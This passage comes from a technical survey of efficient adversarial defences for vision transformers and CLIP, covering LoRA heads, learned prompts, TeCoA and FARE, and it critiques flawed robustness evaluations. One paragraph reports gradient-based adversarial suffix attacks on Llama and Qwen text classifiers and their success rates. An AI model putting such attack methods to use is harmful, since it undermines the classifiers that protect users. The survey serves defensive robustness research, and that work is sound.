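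The choice of layers also matters, but less than these factors. Adapting the patch embedding and the head added about one point for Yuan and colleagues. Methods that leave all the large matrices unchanged do far worse. Training only the patch embedding gave 15.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and training only the LayerNorms gave 21.0%. Hua and colleagues also had a weak result for bias terms. Learned prompts leave the large matrices unchanged too and have the same problem.

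### LoRA on top of frozen multimodal encoders

In *Adversarial Robustness for Unified Multi-Modal Encoders via Efficient Calibration*, Liao, Ren and colleagues (2025) froze the whole encoder. They worked with ImageBind, LanguageBind and UniBind, which embed images, video, audio and other kinds of input in one shared space. Updating such an encoder could spoil the alignment between the types of input, so they added a small network, a projection head, after it. Each type of input has its own head, which first learns to copy the encoder's embeddings of clean inputs and then trains on inputs attacked at 8/255. In one variant, only LoRA matrices inside the head train at this second stage.

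Liao and colleagues report gains in robustness of up to 47.3% at 4/255 with less than 1% of the weights trainable. This is hard to reconcile with the theorem of Nern and colleagues that a linear head can't repair features that an attack has moved into another class's region. A head with several layers can learn more complicated boundaries, but it still can't separate two inputs that the encoder maps to the same point. Without the defence, an attack with a budget of 2/255 removed 95% of UniBind's accuracy on ImageNet and all of it on a set of 3D shapes, so the attack clearly moves the embeddings a long way. The size of the gain therefore depends on how the evaluation attack was built. Liao and colleagues define AutoAttack for the frozen encoder and its fixed class embeddings. If they reused those attacked inputs to test the new head, the robust accuracy is too high, because a real attacker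 would compute gradients through the head as well.

### Language models

Text is made of discrete tokens, so an attacker can't change it slightly as with pixels, and searching for harmful token sequences takes far more computation than PGD. Latent adversarial training avoids the search by applying PGD to the model's internal activations. In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) combined it with a low-rank defence for language models that classify text, for example as spam. The defence freezes the model and trains a low-rank correction to one layer's activations at the last few tokens. The correction has 0.007% to 0.02% as many weights as the model. They also computed the attacks on a copy of the model without a quarter of its feed-forward neurons, then applied them to the full model. Together, the two changes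 cut the computation per training step by 29.6% on average over three models, but robustness fell considerably. For Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews, a gradient-based search for adversarial suffixes succeeded 97% of the time against the undefended model, 2% after full latent adversarial training and 15% with the low-rank defence. For Qwen-2.5-3B, random suffixes succeeded 6% of the time after full training and 38% with the low-rank defence. In *Small Data, Big Noise*, Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026) use a related method against typos and other accidental noise, perturbing token embeddings while training LoRA and similar adapters on small datasets.

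## Learning prompts instead of weights

LoRA and sparse fine-tuning change a small share of what a network computes with. Prompt tuning leaves the pretrained weights almost entirely alone and trains an extra input that the network receives along with each image or caption. Researchers use the word "prompt" for three quite different extra inputs:

| Prompt | What training adjusts | What stays frozen |
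|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | Colour values added to an image before it enters the network | The whole network |
| Learned tokens | Vectors that a vision transformer processes along with the image patches, in its first layer or in every layer | The transformer's weights, though most methods also train a new final layer |
| Learned words | Vectors placed next to the class name in a CLIP caption | CLIP's image encoder and text encoder |

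The main advantage of learning prompts is that it saves storage. Full fine-tuning on a hundred tasks produces a hundred copies of ViT-B, each with 86 million weights, while prompt learning needs only one copy and a small file per task. As with LoRA, the attack steps during training take as much computation as in full fine-tuning.

### Pixel patterns

Chen, Lorenz and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Prompting for Adversarial Robustness*, tried to make a standard ResNet-18 robust on CIFAR-10 by training only a pattern added to the pixels. They trained against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested with up to 100 steps:

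| Defence | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.92 | 0 | 0 |
| One pattern, trained on clean images | 94.48 | 0 | 0 |
| One pattern, trained adversarially | 27.75 | 16.9 | 16.7 |
| One pattern per class, trained separately | 19.69 | 13.91 | 13.58 |
| One pattern per class, trained jointly | 57.57 | 34.75 | 33.63 |

A single pattern fails because it shifts every image in the same way, while the attacker computes a different perturbation for each image. Ten patterns, one per class, are more flexible, but the class of a test image is unknown. The method therefore tries all ten, measures the network's confidence in "cat" with the cat pattern, in "dog" with the dog pattern and so on, and picks the class with the highest confidence. When the patterns are trained separately, the cat pattern learns to push any image towards "cat", including pictures of dogs. Penalizing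 this effect raised robust accuracy from 13.9% to 25.4%, and two further penalties raised it to 34.75%.

That is still a large loss of clean accuracy, and the robust figure may be too high. The training attack included the pattern, but Chen, Lorenz and colleagues describe the test attack only as one against the frozen model, so it may not have accounted for the choice among ten patterns. In *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) tried the class-wise patterns with CLIP on eleven datasets, but the patterns generalized so poorly that the team went back to a single one.

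### Attacks that leave out the prompt

An attack on a prompted network can go wrong if the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels on the original network f(x), without the learned tokens. The deployed model is f(θ_p, x), where θ_p denotes the tokens, and its gradient can point in a different direction.

In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) trained prompt tokens for a standard ViT-B on CIFAR-10 with classic adversarial training, computing the attacks on the network without its tokens. Clean accuracy was 93.2%, and accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack that also left out the tokens was 87.6%. When the attack included the tokens, accuracy fell to 1.15%. With TRADES instead of classic adversarial training, it fell from 84.9% to 1.0%.

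The corrected, or adaptive, attack is ordinary PGD with the tokens included in every forward and backward pass, so each step uses the gradient of the loss on f(θ_p, x) instead of f(x).

Eskandar and colleagues call the original failure gradient obfuscation, which means that a model's gradients are useless for building attacks. They point out that a single-step attack did more damage than the ten-step one, leaving accuracy at 78.9% rather than 87.6%. That label seems too strong, since the prompted network's gradients work well once the attacker uses them. A simpler description is that the ten-step attack was optimized against a different network. Clean accuracy also barely fell, which was another warning sign, because full adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 usually lowers it by ten points or more.

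Keeping the tokens secret is a weak defence against an attacker who can query the model. RayS, a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class and needs no gradients, reduced accuracy to 5.1% for classic adversarial training with tokens and 11.7% for TRADES. But secrecy protects against an attacker who can't query the model, since an attack transferred from other standard networks left both above 66%.

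### What ADAPT achieves

ADAPT, the training method that Eskandar and colleagues propose, uses the adaptive attack in training as well. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(f(\theta_p,x),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{adv}$$

where λ weights the adversarial term. That term is either the classification loss on the attacked image or the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. The second version is nearly TRADES with the tokens included in the attack. Much of the improvement thus comes from attacking the right network, which other researchers had done without giving it a name. Hua and colleagues, for example, generated attacks with the added modules in place when they found that visual prompts from standard weights lag far behind those from robust ones.

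These are the CIFAR-10 results, all under adaptive attacks:

| Training | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, classic adversarial training | 94.84 | 3.04 | 1.7 | 820,000 |
| Tokens, TRADES | 92.64 | 3.17 | 4.2 | 820,000 |
| Tokens, ADAPT with classification loss | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 | 820,000 |
| Tokens, ADAPT with KL | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 | 820,000 |
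| Full fine-tuning, classic | 82.42 | 53.41 | 34.77 | 86 million |
| Full fine-tuning, TRADES | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 | 86 million |

The tables don't list the perturbation budget, but it is probably 8/255, because full fine-tuning reaches 53.4%, close to the 50.5% that Hua and colleagues got with ViT-B at that budget.

ADAPT trains about 1% of the weights and reaches a robust accuracy of about 40%, which Eskandar and colleagues describe as competitive with full fine-tuning. However, it is 14 points behind full fine-tuning under PGD, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is a little over half as high. Low-rank adapters lose much less. FullLoRA, with 1.27 million trainable weights, was about three points behind full fine-tuning under AutoAttack.

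The PGD and AutoAttack evaluations probably differed in some setting, so the ranking of the methods is more trustworthy than the absolute numbers. AutoAttack should be at least as strong as ten PGD steps, yet three of the four older defences score higher under it, including MART (15.3% against 12.1%). Full fine-tuning scores 18 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, a far larger drop than usual.

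"Prompt tuning" is also a slightly generous name for the full method, because it trains the layer that embeds the image patches. That layer accounts for about 590,000 of the 820,000 weights. With the classification loss, the ablation gave these results under adaptive PGD:

| What is trained, besides the final layer | Clean | Robust | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the first layer | 44.72 | 15.24 | 19,000 |
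| Tokens in every layer | 67.45 | 26.75 | 230,000 |
| Tokens in the first layer, patch embedding | 67.80 | 29.44 | 600,000 |
| Tokens in every layer, patch embedding | 79.05 | 38.27 | 820,000 |

Tokens in the first layer give the same fragile network a longer input. Tokens in later layers change the features as the network computes them, which Eskandar and colleagues think is why they help. To check that the gain didn't come from extra weights, they spread a fixed total of 96 tokens over different numbers of layers. Robust accuracy rose from 18.3% with all tokens in one layer to 24.8% with four layers, then stayed between 25% and 26% up to all twelve. The position of the tokens matters, but only the first few layers seem to account for the gain.

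### Learned words for CLIP

With CLIP, a defender can train only the caption and leave the image encoder unchanged. Instead of "a photo of a dog", the text encoder receives trainable vectors followed by the word "dog".

In *Adversarial Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) learned prompts for standard CLIP models with a method called AdvPT. They attacked every training image once, with ten PGD steps at 8/255, and stored the resulting embeddings. Training then no longer needed the image encoder, and adjusted 32 caption vectors so that each stored embedding matched its true class. This avoids repeated attacks, and they report a more than hundredfold speedup on a dataset of pet breeds.

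On eight datasets with a ViT-B/16 encoder, learned prompts raised average accuracy under 40 PGD steps at 16/255 from 13.6% with hand-written captions to 37.0%. The gains ranged from 13 points on ImageNet to 33 on satellite images.

These numbers are hard to trust. The PGD test is a weak attack that pushes the image embedding away from its clean position without using any captions. It leaves the larger ViT-L/14, with no defence, at 50.3% accuracy on the pet breeds, while AutoAttack reduces undefended CLIP to 0.0%. Under AutoAttack, AdvPT's accuracy ranges from about 3% to 30%, depending on the dataset and encoder. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also assume an attacker who knows both encoders but nothing about the prompt tuning. AdvPT can reuse its stored embeddings only under this assumption, because an attack that used the current caption would need new images after each update. Leaving the tuned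 part out of the attack also made the tokens of Eskandar and colleagues look robust.

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the omission. Their method, APT, also trains caption vectors, but recomputes the attack with the current caption at every step. They tested it with 100 PGD steps at 4/255 and averaged the results over eleven datasets. With one caption context shared by all classes, APT's measured robust accuracy was 24.8% when the attack used the learned caption and between 35.3% and 37.9% when it used one of six other captions, such as "a photo of a dog". With a separate context for each class, it was 27.1% when the attack used the learned caption and at least 42.0% when it used one of the others. For hand-written captions, attacking with a different caption from the deployed one changed the result by about three points at most.

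Li and colleagues also tried training on attacks computed against a fixed caption, which would allow stored embeddings as in AdvPT. With 16 images per class and a shared context, robust accuracy was 12.3%, compared with 20.2% when the attack followed the current caption and 10.3% for hand-written captions, so most of the benefit disappeared. They used a different encoder and loss from AdvPT, so this isn't an exact re-test, but it is good evidence that training on stored attacks does little to make a caption robust to an attacker who knows it.

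APT's main results at 4/255 are below (clean / robust accuracy, in %). Every method starts from the same CLIP ViT-B/32 image encoder, already made robust on ImageNet by TeCoA's adversarial fine-tuning.

| Method | 1 image per class | 16 images per class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written caption (no training) | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 33.0 / 10.3 |
| Pixel pattern | 32.2 / 10.5 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 |
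| Linear layer on the image encoder | 19.2 / 8.5 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 54.9 / 27.5 |
| Learned words, shared by all classes | 33.1 / 11.4 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.9 / 24.8 |
| Learned words, separate for each class | 28.1 / 8.1 | 54.2 / 20.7 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

At 1/255, robust accuracy with separate words and all the images (100 per class for ImageNet) rises from 32.1% to 57.1%. The gains at 4/255 hold up under AutoAttack, where hand-written captions reach 8.6%, shared words 19.7% and separate words 22.5%. The pixel pattern's result may understate how well it can work, because its training attacks left out the pattern.

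Learned words help most when there are few training images and a linear layer overfits. With all the data, the two methods are about equally robust, and the separate words are 4.5 points more accurate on clean images.

### Why a caption can only move the boundary

Captions and linear layers are similarly robust because CLIP's caption embeddings function like the rows of weights in a linear layer. They therefore share the limit on robustness that Nern and colleagues' theorem explains for linear heads on frozen features.

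Suppose embeddings are directions in a plane, with cats between 20° and 40° and dogs between 60° and 80°. If the hand-written captions point to 0° and 84°, the boundary is halfway between them, at 42°. An attack that can turn an embedding by 8° can move a cat from 40° to 48°, and CLIP then classifies it as a dog. Learned captions at 8° and 92° put the boundary at 50°, so no attack of this size succeeds on either class. But an attack that can turn embeddings by 60° can move a cat from 30° to 90°, past every dog, and any captions that classify this cat correctly would misclassify the dogs.

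A standard image encoder is much closer to the 60° case. Li and colleagues found that APT, the pixel pattern and the linear layer all failed to make CLIP's standard weights usefully robust, which they attribute to the small number of trainable weights. For captions, the geometry is a stronger reason because it holds for any number of caption vectors. AdvPT's higher scores with standard weights, at four times the budget, are therefore more likely due to an attack that left out the caption than to a better defence.

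### Prompts on both sides

Learned tokens in the image encoder don't have this restriction, because they change the embedding itself. Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models*, train tokens for the image encoder and derive the caption vectors from them through a trainable linear map, with the rest of CLIP frozen. The attack passes through both sets of prompts. The loss is

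$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(p,y)+\lambda\,\big(\cos(z,\tilde z)+1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p,\tilde p)$$

where z and z̃ are the embeddings of the clean and attacked image, and p and p̃ are the class probabilities that CLIP computes from them. The KL term works as in TRADES. The cosine factor is unusual, because it rewards the model for keeping clean and attacked embeddings apart while their predictions agree. This is possible if the embeddings differ mainly in directions parallel to the class boundaries, but it gives up the safer goal of making the embedding move less.

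Zhou and colleagues trained on 16 images per class, about 1% of ImageNet, and report that their method was as robust on other datasets as the best earlier methods, which trained on all of ImageNet. TeCoA's version with image tokens used 200 tokens and the full dataset.

Later methods mostly add to these designs. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) also trains prompts on both sides and uses the original CLIP as a guide to protect clean accuracy, while *MoAPT* (2025) trains several caption prompts instead of one. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns image and text prompts at test time. That makes a fair test harder, because the prompt doesn't exist until the attacked image arrives. To account for it, an attacker has to simulate the defender's training inside every attack step. A test that skips this would repeat the earlier mistake that changed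 a result from 1.15% to 87.6%.

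## Supervised adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP: TeCoA

Li and colleagues trained their captions on a robust image encoder from TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). TeCoA fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images from one labelled dataset, aiming to make it resist attacks on unseen datasets too. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced both the method and the problem in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022).

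### Zero-shot adversarial robustness

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a network for one known task. With CLIP, the defender doesn't know which classes users will choose later, while the attacker knows the task and its correct labels. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, write the defender's problem as

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal T}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D_{\mathcal T}}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

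where 𝒯 is a classification task drawn from all those that users might set, and 𝒟 with the subscript 𝒯 stands for its images and labels. This is the min-max objective of adversarial training with one more average, over tasks that the defender can't see.

Nobody can compute that average, so researchers use a test protocol set out in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). They fine-tune the image encoder adversarially on one dataset, such as ImageNet or TinyImageNet, then measure its zero-shot classification accuracy on other datasets against an attacker with full knowledge of the network. This is called zero-shot robust accuracy. Papers usually report its mean over a dozen or more datasets, so a dataset with two classes counts as much as one with hundreds.

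### The loss

For an attacked image x′ with true class y, the TeCoA loss is

$$L(x',y)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s\cos(g_\omega(x'),t_y)\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp\big(s\cos(g_\omega(x'),t_k)\big)}$$

Here g is the image encoder with weights ω, t_k is the embedding of the caption for class k, and K is the number of training classes. The cosine measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. CLIP multiplies it by a factor s, about 100 in the released models, because an image's similarities to different captions often differ by only a few hundredths.

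The attack maximises this loss over the pixels, and the update minimises it over ω. The text encoder keeps its pretrained weights, which *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) makes explicit in its version of the formula. TeCoA compares every image with the same K captions, whereas CLIP's pretraining used a new set at every step.

### An example with three classes

Suppose the captions name a dog, a wolf and a truck, and a photograph of a dog has the similarities in the first row of this table:

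| | Dog | Wolf | Truck | Probability of "dog" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Attacked image | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 5% | 3.05 |
| Attacked image, after further training | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 88% | 0.13 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to each similarity is s times the predicted probability, with s subtracted for the true class. On the clean image this gives −11.9 for the dog, +11.9 for the wolf and +0.01 for the truck. These gradients determine which pixel changes raise the loss, so PGD makes the image less similar to "dog" and more similar to "wolf", while the truck has almost no effect.

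On the attacked image, the gradients have grown to −95 and +95, with 0.03 for the truck. The weight update therefore pushes the image's embedding in the direction of the dog caption's embedding minus the wolf caption's. One update moves it only slightly, and the last row shows where many updates might take it. *TIMA* (2024) defines the logit margin as the similarity to the most confusing wrong class minus the similarity to the right class. In the example, the attack raises this margin from −0.02 to +0.03, and training brings it back to −0.02.

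Suppose a user adds the caption "a photo of a fox", which wasn't used in training. The updates have also changed the dog image's similarity to this caption, and the size of the change depends on whether the fox caption lies closer to the dog caption or the wolf caption. If the dog image's embedding ends up nearest to the fox caption, the training loss doesn't penalize the error.

### The 2022 results

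Mao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on ImageNet with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. According to *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), training took ten epochs with stochastic gradient descent and two PGD steps per batch. By the K + 1 count, this is about as much computation as 30 ordinary epochs.

The average accuracies are from *Understanding and Benchmarking Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Foundation Models* (2023), the page where Mao and colleagues published their code and invited other teams to submit defences. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

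| Defence | Clean | Robust | Robust / clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.56 | 6.57 | 10% |
| Standard adversarial training, full fine-tuning | 18.49 | 10.62 | 57% |
| TeCoA, visual prompts | 53.00 | 32.00 | 60% |
| TeCoA, full fine-tuning | 55.97 | 38.18 | 68% |

The abstract's claim of an average improvement of over 31 points on ImageNet and 15 zero-shot datasets holds, since the last row is 31.61 points higher than the first. The average isn't purely zero-shot, because it includes ImageNet, on which the network was trained. But even if robust accuracy on ImageNet had risen by 60 points, the other 15 datasets would still have gained 29.7 points on average.

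The test was mild, however, since undefended CLIP still classified 6.57% of the attacked images correctly. When Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked the same undefended ViT-B/32 at 2/255 in *Robust CLIP*, its accuracy was 0.0% both on ImageNet and on average over 13 other datasets.

Standard adversarial training uses class numbers as labels, without captions. It raised robust accuracy by only four points and reduced clean accuracy to 18.49%. The images that the network still classified correctly were fairly resistant to attack, so most of the damage is to clean accuracy. This is probably because training without captions lets the image embeddings drift away from the text embeddings, and zero-shot classification depends on the two matching. Mao and colleagues call this a catch-22, because CLIP is vulnerable unless it is adversarially trained, but that training makes it lose its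 zero-shot ability. They consider TeCoA a partial solution.

They also compared full fine-tuning with visual prompt tuning. Fine-tuning did better when the loss used text guidance, and prompt tuning did better when it didn't. With text guidance, the table shows fine-tuning ahead by 6.2 points of robust accuracy and 3 points of clean accuracy, but it has no row for prompt tuning without text. The pattern makes sense because prompt tuning leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, which limits how far the embeddings can drift when the loss doesn't include captions. With captions in the loss, drift is a smaller problem, and being able to change every weight becomes an advantage.

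### How the labels tie the encoder to ImageNet

The loss depends only on how much more similar an image's embedding is to its true caption than to the other training captions. ImageNet has a single class for airliners, so an encoder that gave every airliner the same embedding could reach a very low loss. Its embeddings could not distinguish one Boeing variant from another. Adversarial training makes the encoder more likely to discard such details, because small details are often the easiest for an attacker to alter.

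The problem is worse with fewer classes. A ViT-B/32 embedding has 512 dimensions and TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so at least 312 independent directions are orthogonal to every training caption's embedding. Moving an image embedding in one of these directions can't change which training class scores highest, but it may well change the prediction among other classes. Even with ImageNet, whose 1,000 captions probably leave no such directions, the loss rewards a higher similarity to the true caption than to the others and doesn't preserve the similarities CLIP had learned.

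Fine-tuning causes some of this forgetting even without adversarial examples. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on clean TinyImageNet images, its accuracy rose on TinyImageNet and fell on the other datasets. TeCoA moved the weights further from their pretrained values than clean fine-tuning did, and clean accuracy dropped substantially.

Schlarmann and colleagues measured the cost dataset by dataset. They trained TeCoA on ImageNet with the larger CLIP ViT-L/14, once at 2/255 and once at 4/255. The table gives accuracy in %, and each robust column uses the budget of the model's own training:

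| Dataset | Clean: CLIP | Clean: TeCoA 2/255 | Clean: TeCoA 4/255 | Robust at 2/255: TeCoA 2/255 | Robust at 4/255: TeCoA 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (training set) | 74.9 | 80.2 | 75.2 | 62.3 | 44.3 |
| STL-10 (ten everyday classes) | 99.3 | 96.1 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 74.3 |
| Caltech (everyday objects) | 83.3 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 70.2 | 60.9 |
| Pet breeds | 93.2 | 80.0 | 76.1 | 69.7 | 55.2 |
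| CIFAR-10 | 95.2 | 87.5 | 79.6 | 63.7 | 37.1 |
| Cars | 77.9 | 50.1 | 37.9 | 22.2 | 8.4 |
| Flowers | 79.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 27.6 | 12.4 |
| Aircraft | 31.8 | 14.0 | 11.8 | 5.8 | 2.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 12.8 | 6.6 |
| Average of all 13 zero-shot datasets | 73.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 43.6 | 31.9 |

Adversarial fine-tuning at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3 points but lowered the zero-shot average by 13.1 points. The 4/255 model lost five or six points on STL-10 and Caltech, whose classes are everyday objects much like ImageNet's. It lost about 40 points on cars and flowers, for which ImageNet has only a few classes.

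Schlarmann and colleagues attribute these losses to the fixed set of ImageNet captions, and the table mostly fits that explanation. It fits less well for satellite images, where accuracy fell just as far with FARE, a method that uses no labels. Satellite images differ greatly from ImageNet's photographs, so any fine-tuning on ImageNet may reduce accuracy on them.

The average also understates the loss of clean accuracy on new classes. Two of the 13 datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-S, contain drawings and sketches of ImageNet classes. On a third, PCAM, which tests tumour detection in tissue samples, CLIP was already close to chance before fine-tuning. Without these three, the 4/255 model's average loss of clean accuracy grows from 18.9 to 22.2 points.

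Schlarmann and colleagues also object that TeCoA doesn't control the length of the embedding. Cosine similarity measures only direction, so training can stretch or shrink every embedding without changing the loss. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and similar systems, which connect CLIP's encoder to a language model, use the embedding without normalizing its length. A language model trained on CLIP's original embeddings may therefore receive quite different inputs after TeCoA.

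### Larger budgets and stronger attacks

Schlarmann and colleagues also changed the training recipe to two epochs with ten PGD steps and the AdamW optimizer. By the K + 1 count, this is equivalent to 22 ordinary epochs, fewer than the 30 of the 2022 recipe, although the training attack is much stronger. They tested with the first two attacks of AutoAttack, using 100 steps each. One of these targets specific wrong classes, whereas Mao and colleagues had used a weaker, untargeted version. The full AutoAttack could still lower Schlarmann and colleagues' robust accuracies a little.

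Robustness transferred unevenly across datasets. Under attacks of size 4/255, the model trained at that size kept 59% of its correct answers on ImageNet and 80% on STL-10, but only 22% on cars and 18% on aircraft. The caption embeddings of two car models are probably much closer together than those of a dog and a truck, so a smaller change to the image embedding is enough to change the answer. The model's higher figure on PCAM, 88%, should be discounted. Its accuracy on that two-class test was 50.0% clean and 44.0% robust, so it almost certainly gives one answer to nearly every image.

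Raising the training budget from 2/255 to 4/255 increased average zero-shot robust accuracy at 4/255 from 27.0% to 31.9%, but lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy at 2/255 from 43.6% to 42.3%. The smaller budget is therefore better for a user who expects only very faint attacks.

The smaller ViT-B/32 does much worse at 4/255. With hand-written captions, the TeCoA ViT-B/32 that Li and colleagues used had about a third of the ViT-L/14's average robust accuracy. The two averages cover different sets of datasets, but that alone can't explain so wide a gap.

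By 2025, other researchers considered the original test easy. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) calls two steps at 1/255 the "light" setting and adds a setting with ten steps at 2/255, then tests with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* trains its TeCoA baseline with the recipe of Schlarmann and colleagues because that recipe performs better. A "TeCoA" baseline in a recent paper may therefore be considerably stronger than the 2022 model, so a gain over TeCoA is hard to interpret without knowing which recipe the baseline used.

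Zhang and colleagues found a weakness in TeCoA's training attack, which targets one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog". When they attacked images of six ImageNet animal classes this way, similarity to that caption always fell. Similarity to richer descriptions written by a language model fell for only 64.8% of the images, and for 28.6% when they also compared the descriptions with separate parts of each image. These percentages count drops in similarity, which don't always cause misclassification, but they suggest that many training attacks exploit the wording of one caption more than the meaning of the class. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained against the average of several descriptions per class, and report at least 3.85% higher zero-shot robust accuracy than the best earlier methods.

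## Unsupervised adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP: FARE

The TeCoA loss trains CLIP's image encoder to match images to the captions of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Schlarmann and colleagues trained their TeCoA encoders as baselines for FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), a method they developed that uses no captions or labels. FARE trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one.

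### The loss

$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the encoder being trained, φ_Org is a frozen copy of the original CLIP encoder, x is the clean image, and z is the attacked image. PGD searches for the z whose embedding under φ is farthest from the embedding of x under φ_Org, and the weight update then reduces that distance. Because the frozen encoder provides the target, training can use any collection of images.

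The loss penalizes changes to the embeddings of clean images without a separate term for them, because the clean image is one of the inputs the attacker may choose. The maximum is therefore at least the distance between the clean image's new and original embeddings. If the loss fell to zero on an image, the new encoder would give that image its original embedding, with or without an attack.

Because FARE preserves the whole image embedding, it also preserves the embedding's similarity to every possible caption. This protects classes outside the training data, which TeCoA's loss does not.

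### Why a small distance preserves similarity

Zero-shot classification depends on the cosine similarity between an image and each caption. Let u be the original embedding of an image, v the new one, and t a caption embedding scaled to length 1. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

$$|\cos(v,t)-\cos(u,t)|\;\le\;\frac{2\,\|v-u\|}{\max(\|u\|,\|v\|)}$$

Since t has length 1, the cosine of u and t is t · u/‖u‖, so the left side is the absolute value of t · (v/‖v‖ − u/‖u‖). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the distance between the two embeddings after each is scaled to length 1.

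By the triangle inequality, the distance between u/‖u‖ and v/‖v‖ is at most the distance from u/‖u‖ to v/‖u‖ plus the distance from v/‖u‖ to v/‖v‖. The first distance is ‖v − u‖/‖u‖. The second is the difference between ‖v‖ and ‖u‖, divided by ‖u‖. It is also at most ‖v − u‖/‖u‖, because two vectors can't differ in length by more than the distance between them. The total is therefore at most 2‖v − u‖/‖u‖. Using u/‖v‖ as the intermediate point gives the same bound with ‖v‖ in the denominator, so the smaller of the two bounds applies.

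For example, let u = (10, 0), v = (10, 1) and t = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity with t is 0.60 for u and 0.68 for v, a difference of 0.08, which is within the bound of 0.20.

The proof doesn't depend on where v comes from. If v is the new embedding of an attacked image, ‖v − u‖ is at most the square root of the FARE loss, so the bound holds for every attack within the budget.

The bound is too loose to be much use as a guarantee. CLIP's similarities to two competing captions often differ by about 0.02, so the prediction is certain to stay the same only if neither similarity changes by more than 0.01. For the bound to ensure that, the embedding must move by less than half a percent of its length. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 moved embeddings of clean ImageNet images by about 5.7 units, so the embeddings would have to be more than 1,100 units long, far longer than CLIP's are. The theorem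 assumes the worst direction of movement, and most movements change the similarity to any one caption much less. It is still a reason to minimise the distance, but accuracy has to be measured to find out whether FARE made the distance small enough.

### Training and zero-shot results

Schlarmann and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-L/14 with the same recipe as their TeCoA baselines (two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps, at a radius of 2/255 or 4/255). They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training. Counting K + 1 = 11 passes per image gives a similar figure, since two epochs of 1.28 million images take 28 million passes, compared with 12.8 billion for 32 epochs of 400 million images.

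They chose the learning rate on the smaller ViT-B/32. A rate ten times higher raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by about five points but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by 4.2 points, so they kept the lower rate. The FARE encoders below therefore favour clean accuracy.

These are the accuracies in %, with the attack budget in the column heading and the training budget beside each encoder:

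| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 other datasets, clean | 13 others, 2/255 | 13 others, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

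On the other datasets, FARE loses about half as much clean accuracy as TeCoA at 2/255 (6.1 points against 13.1). The difference is largest on cars and flowers, where FARE's clean accuracy is 70.5% and 70.6%, about 20 points above TeCoA's.

The robust averages are much closer. Of the encoders trained at 4/255, FARE leads by half a point under attacks of 4/255, but almost all of that lead comes from PCAM, the two-class dataset on which both encoders are at chance. Under attacks of 2/255, the same FARE encoder leads by 3.6 points, and that lead doesn't depend on PCAM.

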